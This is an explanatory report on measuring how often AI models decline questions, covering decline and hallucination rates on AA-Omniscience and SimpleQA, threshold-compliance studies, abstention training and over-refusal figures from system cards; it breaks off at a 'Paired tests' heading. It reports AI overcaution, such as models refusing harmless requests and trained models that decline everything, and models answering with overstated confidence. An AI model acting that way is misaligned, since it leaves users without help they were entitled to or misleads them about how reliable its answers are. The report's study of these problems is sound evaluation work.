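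The published scores are enough to work out how often each model declined at baseline. Without a penalty, a model's score is the share of questions it got right. With a penalty of 1, its score on the same replies is the share right minus the share wrong. Subtracting the second score from the first therefore gives the share wrong, and whatever is left over is the share declined. For o4-mini on SimpleQA, the two scores would be 24 and −51. The difference is 75, which leaves 1% declined. The same subtraction gives these approximate baseline rates for the four models:

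| Model | Baseline decline rate |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% |
| Grok 4 | 4% |
| GPT-5 | 7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 33% |

All four models got the same questions, so the questions can't explain the spread in how often they declined. Differences in knowledge could explain some of it, because a model that knows more answers should decline less. The rest comes from differences in how confident each model must be before it answers, or in how well it judges its own confidence.

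The spread in decline rates also makes accuracy a poor guide to which model knows most. If Claude Opus 4.5 had guessed on the questions it declined and got a fifth of them right, its accuracy would have risen by almost 7 points. Gemini 3 Pro declined so few questions that guessing on them would have added almost nothing.

Unlike the models in the earlier RiskEval work, these models declined more as the stated threshold rose, but the increase was too small. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored worse than a model that declined every question. Under the scoring formula, they must have been right on less than 75% of the questions they answered at a penalty of 3, and less than 90% at a penalty of 9.

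Barring bad luck, a calibrated assistant that applied the threshold would do at least as well as one that declined every question, because it would answer only when it expected to gain. Each model was therefore overactive at these penalties, either because it misjudged its chance of being right or because it failed to apply the threshold.

The models may have declined enough questions in total, but the wrong ones, so it doesn't follow that they should have declined more.

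### Decline rates in current models

The most useful public figures for current models come from AA-Omniscience, a test by Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. The test covers business, law, health, software engineering, the humanities and the sciences. Anthropic, which also uses it, describes it as closed-book, meaning the model has to answer from what it learned in training, without searching the web. According to *AA-Omniscience* (2025), the paper that introduced the test, an AI agent writes the questions from reliable source texts and people review them.

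A right answer scores 1, a wrong answer −1 and an abstention 0, so the penalty for a wrong answer is 1 and the confidence threshold for answering is 50%. The paper presents this as a way to match a model's score to its expected usefulness in practice. A penalty of 1 seems about right for trivia and much too lenient for drug doses, though it is still a great improvement on no penalty.

Scores have risen fast. When the test came out in November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that even the best models scored only slightly above 0 on a scale from −100 to 100. By the start of November 2026, the top score on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* was 54, even though this version dropped questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores.

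The results page gives a net score, an accuracy and a "hallucination rate", but no decline rate. One can work it out, or at least get close. Let A be the share right, E the share wrong and N the share that was neither. The net score S is A − E, and the three shares sum to 1, so

E = A − S

N = 1 − 2A + S

Claude Fable 5.1, at its maximum effort setting, got 68% of questions right and had a net score of 46 (the percentage right minus the percentage wrong). It therefore got 22% wrong, and the remaining 10% were counted as neither right nor wrong.

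For Gemini 4 Carbon, the page's summary of top results gives a net score of 54 and a hallucination rate of 11%. Artificial Analysis defines the hallucination rate h as the number of wrong answers divided by all replies that were not right, or E / (1 − A). Substituting this into the net score gives 1 − S = (1 − A)(1 + h), and so

N = (1 − h)(1 − S) / (1 + h) = 0.89 × 0.46 / 1.11 = 0.37

In the same summary, Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate, 4%, but its net score was not in the top three, so it was at most 46. Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort had a net score of 48 but was not in the top three for accuracy, so it answered at most 66% of the questions correctly.

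| Model | Right | Wrong | Neither | Wrong, as a share of right and wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 37% | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | at most 66% | at most 18% | at least 16% | at most 21% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 24% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | at most 48% | 2 to 4% | at least 50% | at least 4% |

Because the published figures are rounded, Fable 5.1's last share could be anywhere from 8.5% to 11.5%, and Carbon's from 36% to 38%. The limits for the other two could be off by one or two points.

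A bigger problem is that "neither" includes partial answers as well as abstentions. If a question requires two names and the model gives one, the reply counts as "neither" even though the model hasn't declined. The figures for Carbon and Fable 5.1 are therefore upper limits on their decline rates.

With that caveat, the models at the top of the table behave very differently. Fable 5.1 answered more questions correctly than Carbon, but it also gave over four times as many wrong answers. Which model is better depends on how heavily wrong answers are penalized.

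| Penalty L | Gemini 4 Carbon | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 68 |
| 1 | 54 | 46 |
| 3 | 45 | 2 |
| 9 | 18 | −130 |

Fable 5.1 scores higher only if the penalty for a wrong answer is less than about half the reward for a right one. If the penalty is three times the reward, it scores about the same as a model that never answers.

These totals don't show whether Carbon declines too often. It might have got most of those 37% wrong, in which case declining was sensible, or it might have got many right. Finding out would require making it answer them. If it got more than half right, it was declining too often given the benchmark's penalty for wrong answers. Fable 5.1 needs a different check. About 76% of its answers were right, well above 50%, but that average could hide a large group of poor guesses. Finding them would require sorting the answers by the model's confidence.

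### What a hallucination rate measures

Artificial Analysis describes its hallucination rate as how often a model answers wrongly when it should have declined. This measure relies on hindsight, as does Wen and colleagues' formula for abstention recall. In the earlier example of 1,000 questions, the calibrated assistant with a 50% threshold gave 667 right answers and 83 wrong ones, and declined 250 times. Its hallucination rate would be 83 / 333, or 25%, although it made the best possible choice on every question. With a 90% threshold, its rate would be 1.3%.

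The target for this measure is therefore above zero, unless errors are intolerable. A model can reach zero by declining every question, so Gemini 4 Argon's 4% has to be read alongside the fact that it left at least half of the questions without a full answer.

The measure can also make a knowledgeable model look worse than it is. Fable 5.1 got 22% of its replies wrong, but its hallucination rate is about 69% (22 / 32), which a newspaper reader would probably take to mean that most of its answers are false. The denominator leaves out correct answers, so as a model learns more, the rate depends on fewer and harder questions. If the model learned the answers to the questions it used to decline and kept guessing on the others, its hallucination rate would rise while its share of wrong answers stayed the same.

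None of these rates applies directly to an assistant in everyday use, because an assistant with web search can look up most of what it doesn't remember. According to OpenAI's article, some models get close to 100% on SimpleQA, where o4-mini got 24%. A model that declines 37% of closed-book questions may decline very few of them once it can search, so a buyer who wants to know that rate has to test the assistant with its tools switched on.

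### When a new version declines less

Comparing two versions of a model on the same questions gives some evidence about the answers at the margin. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 compares Mythos 5.1 with its predecessor, Mythos 5. (A system card is a developer's report on its tests of a new model.) Anthropic used the public questions from AA-Omniscience and graded each reply as right, wrong or an abstention.

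Mythos 5.1 had a net score of 57, slightly below that of Mythos 5, but the difference was within the margin of error. It abstained less often and gave more right answers and more wrong ones. Since the net score barely changed, the two increases must have been about equal, which means about half of the extra answers were right.

At a penalty of 1, answers that are right half the time average zero points. For a user who considers a wrong answer three times as bad as a right one is good, each such answer loses a point on average (0.5 − 3 × 0.5), and Mythos 5 was the better model for that user's questions.

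An average of 50% also means that the newer version probably gave some answers that even the benchmark's lenient penalty did not justify. If a calibrated model lowers its threshold from 70% to 50%, each extra answer has between a 50% and a 70% chance of being right, so the model should get about 60% of them right. For the average to fall to 50%, some of the extra answers must be more likely wrong than right, unless every one has exactly a 50% chance.

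This estimate is rough. Artificial Analysis originally published 600 of the questions, and with that many the margin of error on a net score is around 6 points, though a comparison on identical questions is somewhat more precise. If Mythos 5.1 answered an additional 10% of the questions and the true difference in net score was anywhere from -3 to +3 points, between 35% and 65% of the extra answers would be right. The newer version may also have corrected some of its predecessor's mistakes. If it did so on 2% of all the questions, that alone would raise the net score by 4 points, and the net score would stay level if only 30% of the extra answers were right.

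A net score alone gives little information about how often a model declines. A model can score 57 by getting 57% of the questions right and declining the rest, or by getting 78.5% right and 21.5% wrong and declining none. Mythos 5.1 was close to the second case. It declined only about 2% of the questions, so it must have got about 77.5% right and 20.5% wrong.

That figure is a useful check on the 10% for Fable 5.1, because Anthropic states that the two are the same model with different safeguards. The harder questions in v1.1 explain very little of the rise in the decline rate from 2% to 10%. Dropping questions that a model answers correctly increases its wrong and declined shares by the same factor, because the total falls while the number of wrong and declined answers stays the same. The wrong share rose only from 20.5% to 22%, and the same factor would raise the declined share from 2%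 to a little over 2%. Sampling error is too small to make up the difference.

Most of the other 8 points must come from something else. Some may come from partial answers, and some from the safeguards on Fable 5.1, which can block a reply or pass the conversation to an older model. Artificial Analysis lists its Fable 5.1 results as including such a fallback. A developer who took 10% as the model's rate of admitting ignorance could overstate that rate several times over.

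### Questions with no good answer

Every question in SimpleQA and AA-Omniscience has an answer, so a model should decline only when it probably doesn't know that answer. Other questions have no answer, or none that anyone could work out from what the user has supplied. A model has almost no chance of answering these correctly, so it should decline nearly all of them if wrong answers carry any penalty.

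An assistant should decline close to 100% of the questions labelled unanswerable, but not exactly 100%, because some labels are wrong and others go out of date. A question about who will win the 2026 World Cup had no answer when someone wrote it in 2024, but it has one now. Graders may also disagree about how to score questions with false premises. If a user asks why Einstein failed mathematics at school and the assistant replies that he didn't, some graders will record an abstention and others a correct answer.

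The broadest test of this sort is AbstentionBench, by Kirichenko and colleagues. Its best-known result is that reasoning training, which teaches a model to work through a problem at length before it answers, reduced abstention by 24% on average. Abstention fell even in mathematics and science, the subjects this training is meant to improve. Larger models did little better than smaller ones.

A likely reason is that reasoning training mostly uses problems with checkable answers. A model rewarded only for producing a final number gets no practice at recognizing when the number can't be found. Accuracy-only tests create a similar incentive to answer rather than decline. The models in that study date from 2025 or earlier, so the size of the drop is weak evidence about current models.

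A high decline rate on unanswerable questions means nothing by itself, because a model that declines everything gets 100%. The test also needs answerable questions, and they should match the unanswerable ones as closely as possible. The dog owner's question about prednisone makes a good pair with a version in which the owner adds that the dog weighs 10 kg. Here are three invented assistants, each facing 100 such pairs:

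| | Declines without the weight | Declines with the weight |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant C | 95 | 60 |
| Assistant D | 80 | 5 |
| Assistant E | 100 | 100 |

D is the only model whose rate of declining depends much on whether the weight is given, though it ranks worst by the first column alone and E ranks best. C seems to react to something else, perhaps any question about medicine and dosage.

The close match between the two versions makes this visible. If the answerable questions had been about geography, C might have answered nearly all of them, and an auditor would have mistaken a difference in how C treats medicine and geography for an ability to notice missing information. Matching also controls for difficulty, because an assistant that declines the complete version as well may just be bad at the subject.

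Medical questions need more care than this example suggests, because a question with a missing detail often still has a good answer. Someone who reports sudden chest pain without giving their age or medical history should still be told to get emergency help. An assistant that withheld that advice until it had a full history would be dangerously overcautious. Before anyone labels such a question unanswerable, a clinician should check that no useful reply is possible without the missing detail.

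Multiple-choice exam questions are easier to convert. Removing the correct option makes the question unanswerable as posed, and the original serves as its match. The test must then offer "none of these" or accept a refusal to choose, since otherwise it forces the error it is meant to count. Even so, it measures something fairly narrow, because patients who describe their symptoms don't supply a list of possible answers.

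The share of unanswerable questions in the test also affects the results. Suppose Assistant D always declined 80% of unanswerable questions and 5% of answerable ones. In a test where half the questions are unanswerable, it would decline 42.5% of them, and 94% of those declines would be on unanswerable questions. If 1 in 100 questions from real users were unanswerable, it would decline 5.75% of them, and only 14% of those declines would be on unanswerable questions. A developer who had seen only the test would be surprised when users complained that the assistant was declining answerable questions.

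### People as the reference

For some questions, nobody can say in advance whether an answer exists. For example, a user might send a photograph of a street and ask what a distant, blurred sign says. Legibility is a matter of degree, so the auditor can show people the same image and question and use the share who decline to answer as the reference.

An auditor has to compare the model's refusals with people's question by question. Suppose most people decline the same 30 of 100 image questions, and a model also declines 30. If the model chose its 30 at random, only about 9 would be questions that people decline, even though the totals match. The auditor should also include clearer photographs of the same signs, because a model that declines those too isn't responding to the blur. The dosage test needs the dog's weight for the same reason.

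Whether people answer a question about an image is good evidence of whether the image contains the answer, but weaker evidence of whether the model should answer. A model may recognise a beetle species that most people can't name, and it would be overcautious to decline just because they would. It may also be worse than people at reading a clock face or counting objects, in which case it should decline those questions more often than they do. People's answers also depend on how much they think a mistake matters. Volunteers with nothing at stake may guess freely at what a sign says, but they would be more careful if it were a warning label. The volunteers' instructions should therefore state the same penalty for mistakes as the model's instructions.

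## Testing whether declining follows confidence or the wording of the prompt

An assistant's decline rate reflects its calibration only if the assistant treats declining as an option, has a usable estimate of its chance of being right, and declines when that estimate falls below a threshold set by the stakes. An assistant can fail one of these conditions and still have a decline rate that looks reasonable. For example, if its instructions include "say you don't know when unsure", it might decline 30% of questions because of that sentence, and decline the same 30% whether a mistake loses one point or a hundred.

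### What one line in the prompt can do

In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (November 2026), Dongsun Moon tested each condition on the same questions. The main tests used 12 checkpoints (versions of a model saved at different stages of training) from four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. The prompt told the model to abstain if its chance of being right was below t, and said that abstaining would earn a fraction t of the credit for a right answer. In some conditions, an extra line told the model to reply with only its answer or with "I abstain".

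The table gives the mean abstention rate on 500 short factual questions. For comparison, the last row gives the rate that would result if a program outside the model estimated each answer's chance of being right and applied the threshold.

| | No scoring rule | t = 0.5 | t = 0.75 | t = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring rule only | 4% | 24% | 20% | 19% |
| With the "I abstain" line | 54% | 93% | 91% | 92% |
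| Threshold applied outside the model | – | 54% | 83% | 96% |

At a threshold of 75%, the extra line in the prompt raised abstention from 20% to 91%. With the line, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points. Without it, the same change lowered abstention by 5.5 points, although a higher threshold should raise abstention.

At a threshold of 50%, the same models declined too rarely by the benchmark without the line and too often with it. At 90%, their rate with the line looks nearly perfect, so an auditor who tested only that condition would have passed them.

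Abstention had little room to rise from 93%, but Moon also tested four other models that abstained on 38% to 66% of questions with the line. Raising the threshold changed their abstention rates by at most 3.4 points.

Other changes of wording also affected the abstention rate. At a threshold of 75%, two paraphrases of the scoring rule gave rates of 35% and 10%. Asking for a reply of a few words lowered the rate to 9%. When the prompt allowed "I don't know" but set no threshold, the rate was 55%. Naming the abstention reply therefore seems to affect the rate more than restricting the format does, much as adding a "no opinion" option changes how people answer surveys.

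### The monotonicity check

Suppose a model estimates that it has a 40% chance of being right about a question. It should decline whether the threshold for answering is 50%, 75% or 90%. If its estimate stays the same, a model that declines a question at one threshold should also decline it at every higher one. An auditor can check this without an answer key or any measure of the model's confidence.

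The check can find problems that the overall rate hides. Suppose a model declines 20 of 100 questions at a threshold of 50% and 30 at a threshold of 90%. The total rises, as it should, but if the model answers 15 of the original 20 at the higher threshold, it has broken the rule on 15% of the questions.

Moon ran the check at five thresholds, without the "I abstain" line. The checkpoints broke the rule on 1.4% to 40.1% of questions, with a mean of 13.5%. A model that declined a new random 20% of questions at each threshold would break it on about 56%. So the models were responding to something about the questions, even though they were not applying the threshold.

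Some violations may be noise on borderline questions, and stating a threshold could also change the model's estimate. An auditor can gauge the noise by rewording the prompt while keeping the threshold fixed. A model can pass the check by declining everything, so passing proves little. With the "I abstain" line, no checkpoint broke the rule on more than 7.6% of questions, mainly because the models declined nearly every question.

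### When the prompt supplies the probability

A model may ignore the threshold because it cannot estimate how likely it is to be right. To rule this out, Moon showed the models their own answers to 50 questions, stated a probability that each answer was correct, and asked whether to give it or abstain. If the stated probability is 70%, a model should give the answer at a threshold of 50% and abstain at 90%. If the stated probability is 95%, the model should give the answer at both thresholds.

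Moon measured how much less willing the models were to answer when the threshold rose from 50% to 90%. The score is the drop in willingness at probabilities where the higher threshold should change the decision, minus the drop at probabilities where it should not. A model that follows the rule exactly scores 1, and one that ignores the threshold scores 0. The 12 checkpoints averaged 0.037.

They did better, at 0.182, when the prompt contained only the numbers, without the question and answer. Some of them could apparently do the comparison but didn't when the prompt included a real answer. Two larger models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, scored 0.46 and 0.31 with their own answers shown. Yet with the "I abstain" line, raising the threshold changed how often they abstained on ordinary questions by only 3.4 and 2.6 points.

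A poor score on this test doesn't prove that a model failed to compare the stated probability with the threshold, because in two of the four model families the model's own view of the answer affected its decision about as much as the stated probability did.

The models had some usable information about their accuracy, but their stated confidence didn't reflect it. Nine of the 12 checkpoints stated a confidence of 90% or higher at least 84% of the time, but none of the 12 got more than 61% of the questions right when forced to answer. Asking the model in a new chat whether its answer was true, and reading the probability it gave to each option, produced a better signal. Given one right answer and one wrong one, this score ranked the right answer higher 66% to 83% of the time, depending on the checkpoint. It is unclear whether the models used that information in their own decisions, because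 the result changed with the grading program.

### Evidence that confidence does drive abstention

Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) reached a more favourable conclusion in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*. They gave GPT-4o, a 2024 model from OpenAI, 1,000 factual questions with four options each. They measured its confidence from the probabilities it assigned to the options, after correcting these for overconfidence. Then they asked the same questions with a fifth option, to abstain, and a warning that it was better to be safe than sorry.

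GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of the questions. Its earlier confidence predicted whether it would abstain far better than the difficulty or subject of the question did. The model was equally likely to answer or abstain when its confidence was about 77%, although nobody had given it that threshold.

The switch at 77% confidence was gradual. The fitted curve implies GPT-4o would still abstain about 27% of the time when 97% confident. It was also poor at choosing which questions to decline. It got 63.7% of questions right when it had to answer them all, and 69.1% of the ones it chose to answer when it was later allowed to decline. If its underlying answers stayed the same, it would have got about 60% of the declined questions right.

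To test whether confidence affects abstention, Kumaran and colleagues changed the internal activations of Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google. They took the difference between its average activations on high-confidence and low-confidence questions, then added or subtracted that difference while the model worked on new questions. The abstention rate was 66.5% with the strongest push towards low confidence and 7.0% with the strongest push towards high confidence. In a statistical analysis, changes in confidence accounted for 67% of the effect, and a change in how the model turned confidence into a decision accounted for 26%.

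This is good evidence that something close to confidence causes abstention. But the team sorted the questions by how far the model's confidence in its best answer exceeded its confidence in the abstention option, so the push may have acted partly on the abstention option. The push also changed how often the model declined much more than how well it chose. The share of questions it answered rose from 33.5% to 93%, while accuracy on the answered questions fell only from 59.2% to 53.7%.

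Telling the models a threshold also changed their behaviour, but not by the right amount. When GPT-4o was 80% confident and the stated threshold was 46%, it should have answered, but it abstained half the time. Gemma barely responded to the prompt that worked for GPT-4o, so the team tried 20 paraphrases and used the one that produced the most abstention at a threshold of 100%.

The two studies are compatible because confidence helps determine which questions a model declines, while the prompt strongly influences how many it declines. Kumaran and colleagues told the models to estimate their chance of being right before comparing it with the threshold, which may explain why they saw a larger response than Moon did.

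### Penalties and rewards

RiskEval, the test that found flat abstention rates, comes from Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* They tested ten models, including GPT-5-mini and Gemini-3-Flash, with penalties for wrong answers ranging from 0.1 to 100. As the penalty rises, the confidence needed to justify answering should rise from 9% to 99%, yet the models kept answering nearly everything. Their stated confidence hardly changed either. At penalties of 10 or more, GPT-5-mini's choices to answer or decline matched its stated confidence on only 26% of questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test. Telling the models to use their confidence when deciding made almost no difference.

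Models respond more to a reward for abstaining. In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) told GPT-5 mini how many points it would earn for a right answer, a wrong answer and an abstention. After each abstention, they asked for its best guess to see whether it would have got the question wrong. The table adds the threshold that would earn the most points under each set of payoffs.

| Right / wrong / abstain | Best threshold | Share of errors declined | Share of right answers kept |
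|---|---|---|---|
| +1 / −1 / +0.4 | 70% | 48% | 90% |
| +100 / −1 / +0.4 | 1.4% | 40% | 94% |
| +1 / −100 / +0.4 | 99.4% | 47% | 91% |
| +1 / −1 / +40 | Never answer | 78% | 68% |

Making the penalty a hundred times larger had almost no effect. The same increase in the reward for abstaining had a substantial effect, but the model still answered many questions when answering was always a mistake.

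This seems to conflict with Moon's results, since the threshold in that prompt was itself the reward for abstaining. Moon suggests that whether a prompt rewards abstaining matters more than the size of the reward. A reward of 40 points is also larger than anything answering could earn, so a model can determine that abstaining is better without estimating its confidence.

### How far the results carry over to frontier models

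Moon's largest models had 32 billion parameters, and in three families the larger model responded more to the threshold when the prompt supplied the probability. The frontier models that Kalai and colleagues tested also abstained more as the threshold rose, though not enough. These results suggest that leading models respond at least partly to a stated threshold.

Larger models are also sensitive to wording. When Zong and colleagues told GPT-5 mini to say "I don't know" if it was uncertain, the share of questions it answered fell from 97% to 29%. Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite's share fell from nearly 100% to 70%. The small Llama-3-8B answered 0.2% under the same instruction.

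These models are all weaker than the best ones of late 2026, so the percentages are poor predictions for a current assistant. The tests are much more reusable. An auditor needs only a set of questions, several thresholds and several wordings to run them on any assistant that accepts instructions.

Real users seldom state a scoring rule, so ignoring one does little direct harm, but it undermines any audit based on the decline curve.

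### Correcting the rate with instructions

Changing the prompt is the easiest remedy. The full I-CALM prompt includes a request to state confidence, the payoffs in the first row of the table above, and principles such as not making assumptions without evidence. With this prompt, GPT-5 mini answered 56% of questions and got 35.5% of those wrong, compared with 53.3% when it answered almost everything.

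Each part of the prompt helped. When the prompt didn't ask the model for its confidence, coverage fell to 25% and the model became worse at choosing which questions to decline.

Even with this improvement, GPT-5 mini's answers averaged 0.29 points under the announced scoring (0.645 − 0.355), less than the 0.4 it would have received for declining. Answers from the other two models in the main comparison also averaged less than 0.4. For GPT-5 mini, ranking answers by stated confidence and releasing the same number of answers from the top gave a slightly lower error rate (32.3%) than the I-CALM prompt. The prompt did better than this ranking for the other two models.

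A developer who adds a request for short replies to the prompt may unintentionally change the decline rate, so the rate needs testing again after every edit.

### Training with three-way rewards

Developers can instead train a model with a reward for right answers, a penalty for wrong ones and zero for declining. Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, did this with a small model on hard mathematics problems. Training with a penalty of 10 instead of 0 cut wrong answers from 11.4% of problems to 2.75%, while the share of problems the model declined rose from almost nothing to 34%.

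That amounts to about one error avoided for every four problems declined. This is worthwhile at a penalty of 10, where declining is the better choice if the chance of error is above 9%, but it would be far too cautious at a penalty of 1. The method produces a separate model for each penalty. When Mohamadi and colleagues trained one model to adjust to the penalty in its prompt, it responded only weakly.

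Training can also make a model decline too often. On logic puzzles, a penalty of 20 produced a model that declined everything. With a penalty of 10, abstention on the easy puzzles rose to 97% early in training and later fell to 10%, so stopping at the peak would have produced a model that declined nearly all of them.

*Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient and the KL Anchor* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) explains how such a collapse can happen. If answering everything loses points on average, training makes the model less likely to answer. Because questions share parts of the network, this affects even questions the model would get right. The reward's effect on the probability of answering, a, is proportional to a(1 − a). This factor is 0.25 when the model answers half the time and 0.0099, about 25 times smaller, when it answers 1% of the time.

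Developers usually add a term, the KL anchor, that pulls the model back towards its original behaviour. The same factor weakens that pull, so nothing brings the model back quickly. Meanwhile the average reward rises towards zero, which looks like progress. Within ten training steps in one experiment, a model stopped answering questions it could still solve. Plotting coverage beside the reward would expose the problem.

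Some training methods also cancel the effect of the penalty's size. They sample a group of replies to each question, subtract the average reward and divide by the spread of rewards. If one of eight replies answers and the other seven decline, the answer scores +2.65 if it is right and −2.65 if it is wrong, however large the penalty. The model then learns a threshold of 50%, even if the developer chose a penalty of 4.5 to get a threshold of 82%.

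The opposite problem arises when a model never declines. Terven and colleagues note that if all the sampled replies are answers, changing the threshold shifts every reward equally. Training subtracts the average reward, which cancels the shift, so the model learns nothing from the change. In their 12 training runs with such rewards, none of the variations they tested gave a consistent gain.

Moon tried supervised training instead, with examples of when to answer at thresholds of 50% and 90%. The resulting model answered 31% of questions at the 50% threshold but only 17% at 30%, an easier threshold it hadn't been trained on. Training on four thresholds removed almost all such reversals. Even so, adding "Keep your reply to a few words" to the prompt made the model answer 93% of questions at a threshold of 75%, up from about 5%.

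### Applying the threshold outside the model

The remaining approach is to have a separate program filter the model's answers, as Terven and colleagues did. Raising the threshold then cannot increase coverage, and the wording of the prompt has fewer ways to affect the result.

However, the confidence estimate has to be accurate. When Wang and colleagues applied the correct threshold to stated confidence, GPT-5-mini's average score on Humanity's Last Exam at high penalties rose from −0.54 to −0.09, on a scale that divides the points by one plus the penalty. All ten models improved, but because their stated confidence was too high, they all still scored below the zero they would have got by declining every question.

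Moon corrected the estimates using questions with known answers. At a 50% threshold, the external program scored clearly higher than the "I abstain" line for all 12 checkpoints, mostly because it released more answers. The average gain was uncertain at 75% and tiny at 90%.

The correction did not transfer reliably. A program calibrated on TriviaQA and used on PopQA, which includes many obscure subjects, released 29% of answers at a threshold of 75% and scored worse than if it had declined every question. A program calibrated on PopQA and used on TriviaQA was too cautious, though it did better than the "I abstain" line at a threshold of 50%.

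Most of the extra coverage from Terven and colleagues' trained filter came at the stricter of their two thresholds, 85%. At that threshold, the untrained filter released two of 2,000 TriviaQA answers, while the trained one released 21%, with an error rate of 11%. Davidov, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Quit*, trained a small network to estimate a model's chance of success while it was still working on a long reasoning problem, and stopped attempts when the chance looked low. When the system declined 90% of the problems in a hard mathematics test, 91% of the remaining answers were right, compared with 75% for the best alternative they tried.

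Che and colleagues propose combining training with an external threshold. The model always answers and reports a confidence c, and training rewards both correct answers and accurate confidence reports. One suitable score for the report is 1 − (Y − c)², where Y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, because the expected score is highest when c equals the true chance of being right. In their experiments, the method raised coverage, accuracy and calibration together.

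Other results are less encouraging. Mohamadi and colleagues found that a model trained with three-way rewards beat a similar confidence-trained model whenever errors carried a penalty. When Moon trained one model to report its confidence, the model gave 29% for nearly every answer in two of three runs.

An external threshold is still the best choice for a developer who can label a sample of the assistant's real questions, because its failures are the easiest to find and correct. The sample doesn't have to be huge. In one of Moon's tests at a threshold of 75%, a program calibrated on 100 labelled questions did worse than declining every question, while one calibrated on 200 did better. Using all 2,540 improved the result only a little more. The developer has to label a new sample when the mix of questions changes.

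## Measuring refusals of harmless requests

When someone asks for help, the assistant usually can't find out what that person will do with it, so it has to act on the chance of harm. Let p be the chance that the sender will use the help to do harm, H the size of that harm, and B the benefit to a sender with a legitimate purpose. Refusing is better than helping if

p × H > (1 − p) × B

which rearranges to

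p > B / (B + H)

This is Chow's rule with H / B as the penalty.

| Harm compared with benefit | Refuse if the chance of harm is above |
|---|---|
| Equal | 50% |
| 20 times as large | 4.8% |
| 1,000 times as large | 0.1% |
| 1,000,000 times as large | 0.0001% |

Suppose a lock-picking tutorial does 20 times as much harm when a burglar uses it as it does good when a locked-out tenant does. If 1 in 200 people who ask for it is a burglar, the assistant should write it. This comparison should count only the harm that the reply adds. If a burglar can find the same tutorial in a library, refusing prevents very little harm.

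Anthropic's constitution, which describes how the company wants its Claude models to behave, suggests an exercise that helps estimate p. The model imagines everyone who might plausibly send the same message and looks for the response that would be best across the whole group. If 1,000 people ask which cleaning products are dangerous to mix, nearly all of them want to avoid an accident, and the rest could get the same information from the product label. If they ask how to make a pathogen spread more easily, even one dangerous person among the 1,000 could justify refusing them all.

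The exercise doesn't supply the numbers, and a tenfold error in H moves the threshold about tenfold. Developers also can't easily test whether an assistant's estimates of p are calibrated, because they seldom learn what people did with the help they got. Most tests of refusal therefore use requests that someone has labeled in advance.

### Why most blocks can fall on harmless users

Many assistants also rely on separate safety filters. Suppose a filter checks a million sessions and catches 95% of the 1,000 that are harmful. The next table compares two rates at which it might wrongly flag the harmless ones.

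| | Flags 1% of harmless sessions | Flags 0.1% of harmless sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful sessions blocked | 950 | 950 |
| Harmless sessions blocked | 9,990 | 999 |
| Share of all sessions blocked | 1.1% | 0.19% |
| Share of blocks that are deserved | 8.7% | 49% |

A filter that correctly allows 99% of harmless sessions still blocks more than ten of them for each harmful one it blocks, because harmless sessions are far more common. On average, the filter does more good than harm if a harmful session is more than about 10.5 times as bad as a harmless one is useful.

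The table also gives a quick check on any reported block rate. The share of blocks that are deserved can't exceed the share of sessions that are harmful divided by the share that are blocked. If a filter blocks 5% of sessions and 0.1% of sessions are harmful, at most 2% of its blocks are deserved, even if it catches every harmful session.

### Over-refusal rates in developers' tests

Anthropic reports over-refusal in its system cards. Its testers write harmless requests on sensitive topics covered by its usage policy, send each as a single message, and count refusals. They also test a separate set of requests that plainly violate the policy. In November 2025, Anthropic ran both sets in six languages, using translations of the same prompts.

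| Model | Harmless requests refused | Violating requests that got a harmful reply |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.05% | 1.13% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.10% | 0.69% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.13% | 0.86% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.23% | 0.22% |

Opus 4.5 refused over four times as many harmless requests as Sonnet 4.5 and gave about a fifth as many harmful replies. A stricter threshold for refusing could produce that pattern without any improvement in judgement. Better judgement would reduce both refusals of harmless requests and harmful replies.

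Opus 4.1 has a lower rate, 0.08%, in Anthropic's *System Card Addendum* (August 2025), which covered only English. Nearly all of the rise in the November average comes from Arabic, at 0.29%. The English rate was then 0.09%, and the other languages were close to that, so the model hadn't become more cautious. The August figure also had a margin of error of 0.09 percentage points, and at rates this low, small differences are meaningful only with very large samples.

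Opus 4.5 refused slightly more of the harmless requests when it could reason at length (0.27%) than when it couldn't (0.18%), mostly because of legitimate questions about chemical weapons, cybersecurity and human trafficking. The other recent models showed no such increase.

These figures don't measure the refusal rate users see. Most everyday requests are less sensitive than the test prompts, which would make the real rate lower. But the testers chose requests they knew were harmless, and real requests are often ambiguous, which would make it higher. By November 2025 Anthropic considered both sets nearly saturated, meaning models scored too close to perfect for the sets to separate them well. Anthropic's February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6 adds harder tests.

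The summaries of later cards describe over-refusal in words. Anthropic calls the rate very low for Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and puts Claude Opus 5's rate among the lowest of any recent model. On cybersecurity tests in Claude Code, the company's programming tool, Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more harmless ones. A security engineer therefore needs the over-refusal rate for security work, because a low overall rate may not hold there.

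OpenAI tests its models on harder material. The main safety tests in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) draw on difficult conversations from real use, including ones that earlier models handled badly. OpenAI warns that the error rates don't represent ordinary traffic. A chart in the card shows Astra doing better than GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 at both handling harmful requests safely and helping with legitimate ones. Improvement on both measures is better evidence of improved judgement than a fall in refusals alone. But the two companies' rates are not comparable, because they use different prompts and graders. An outside test is more useful for a comparison that includes Google.

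### Paired tests

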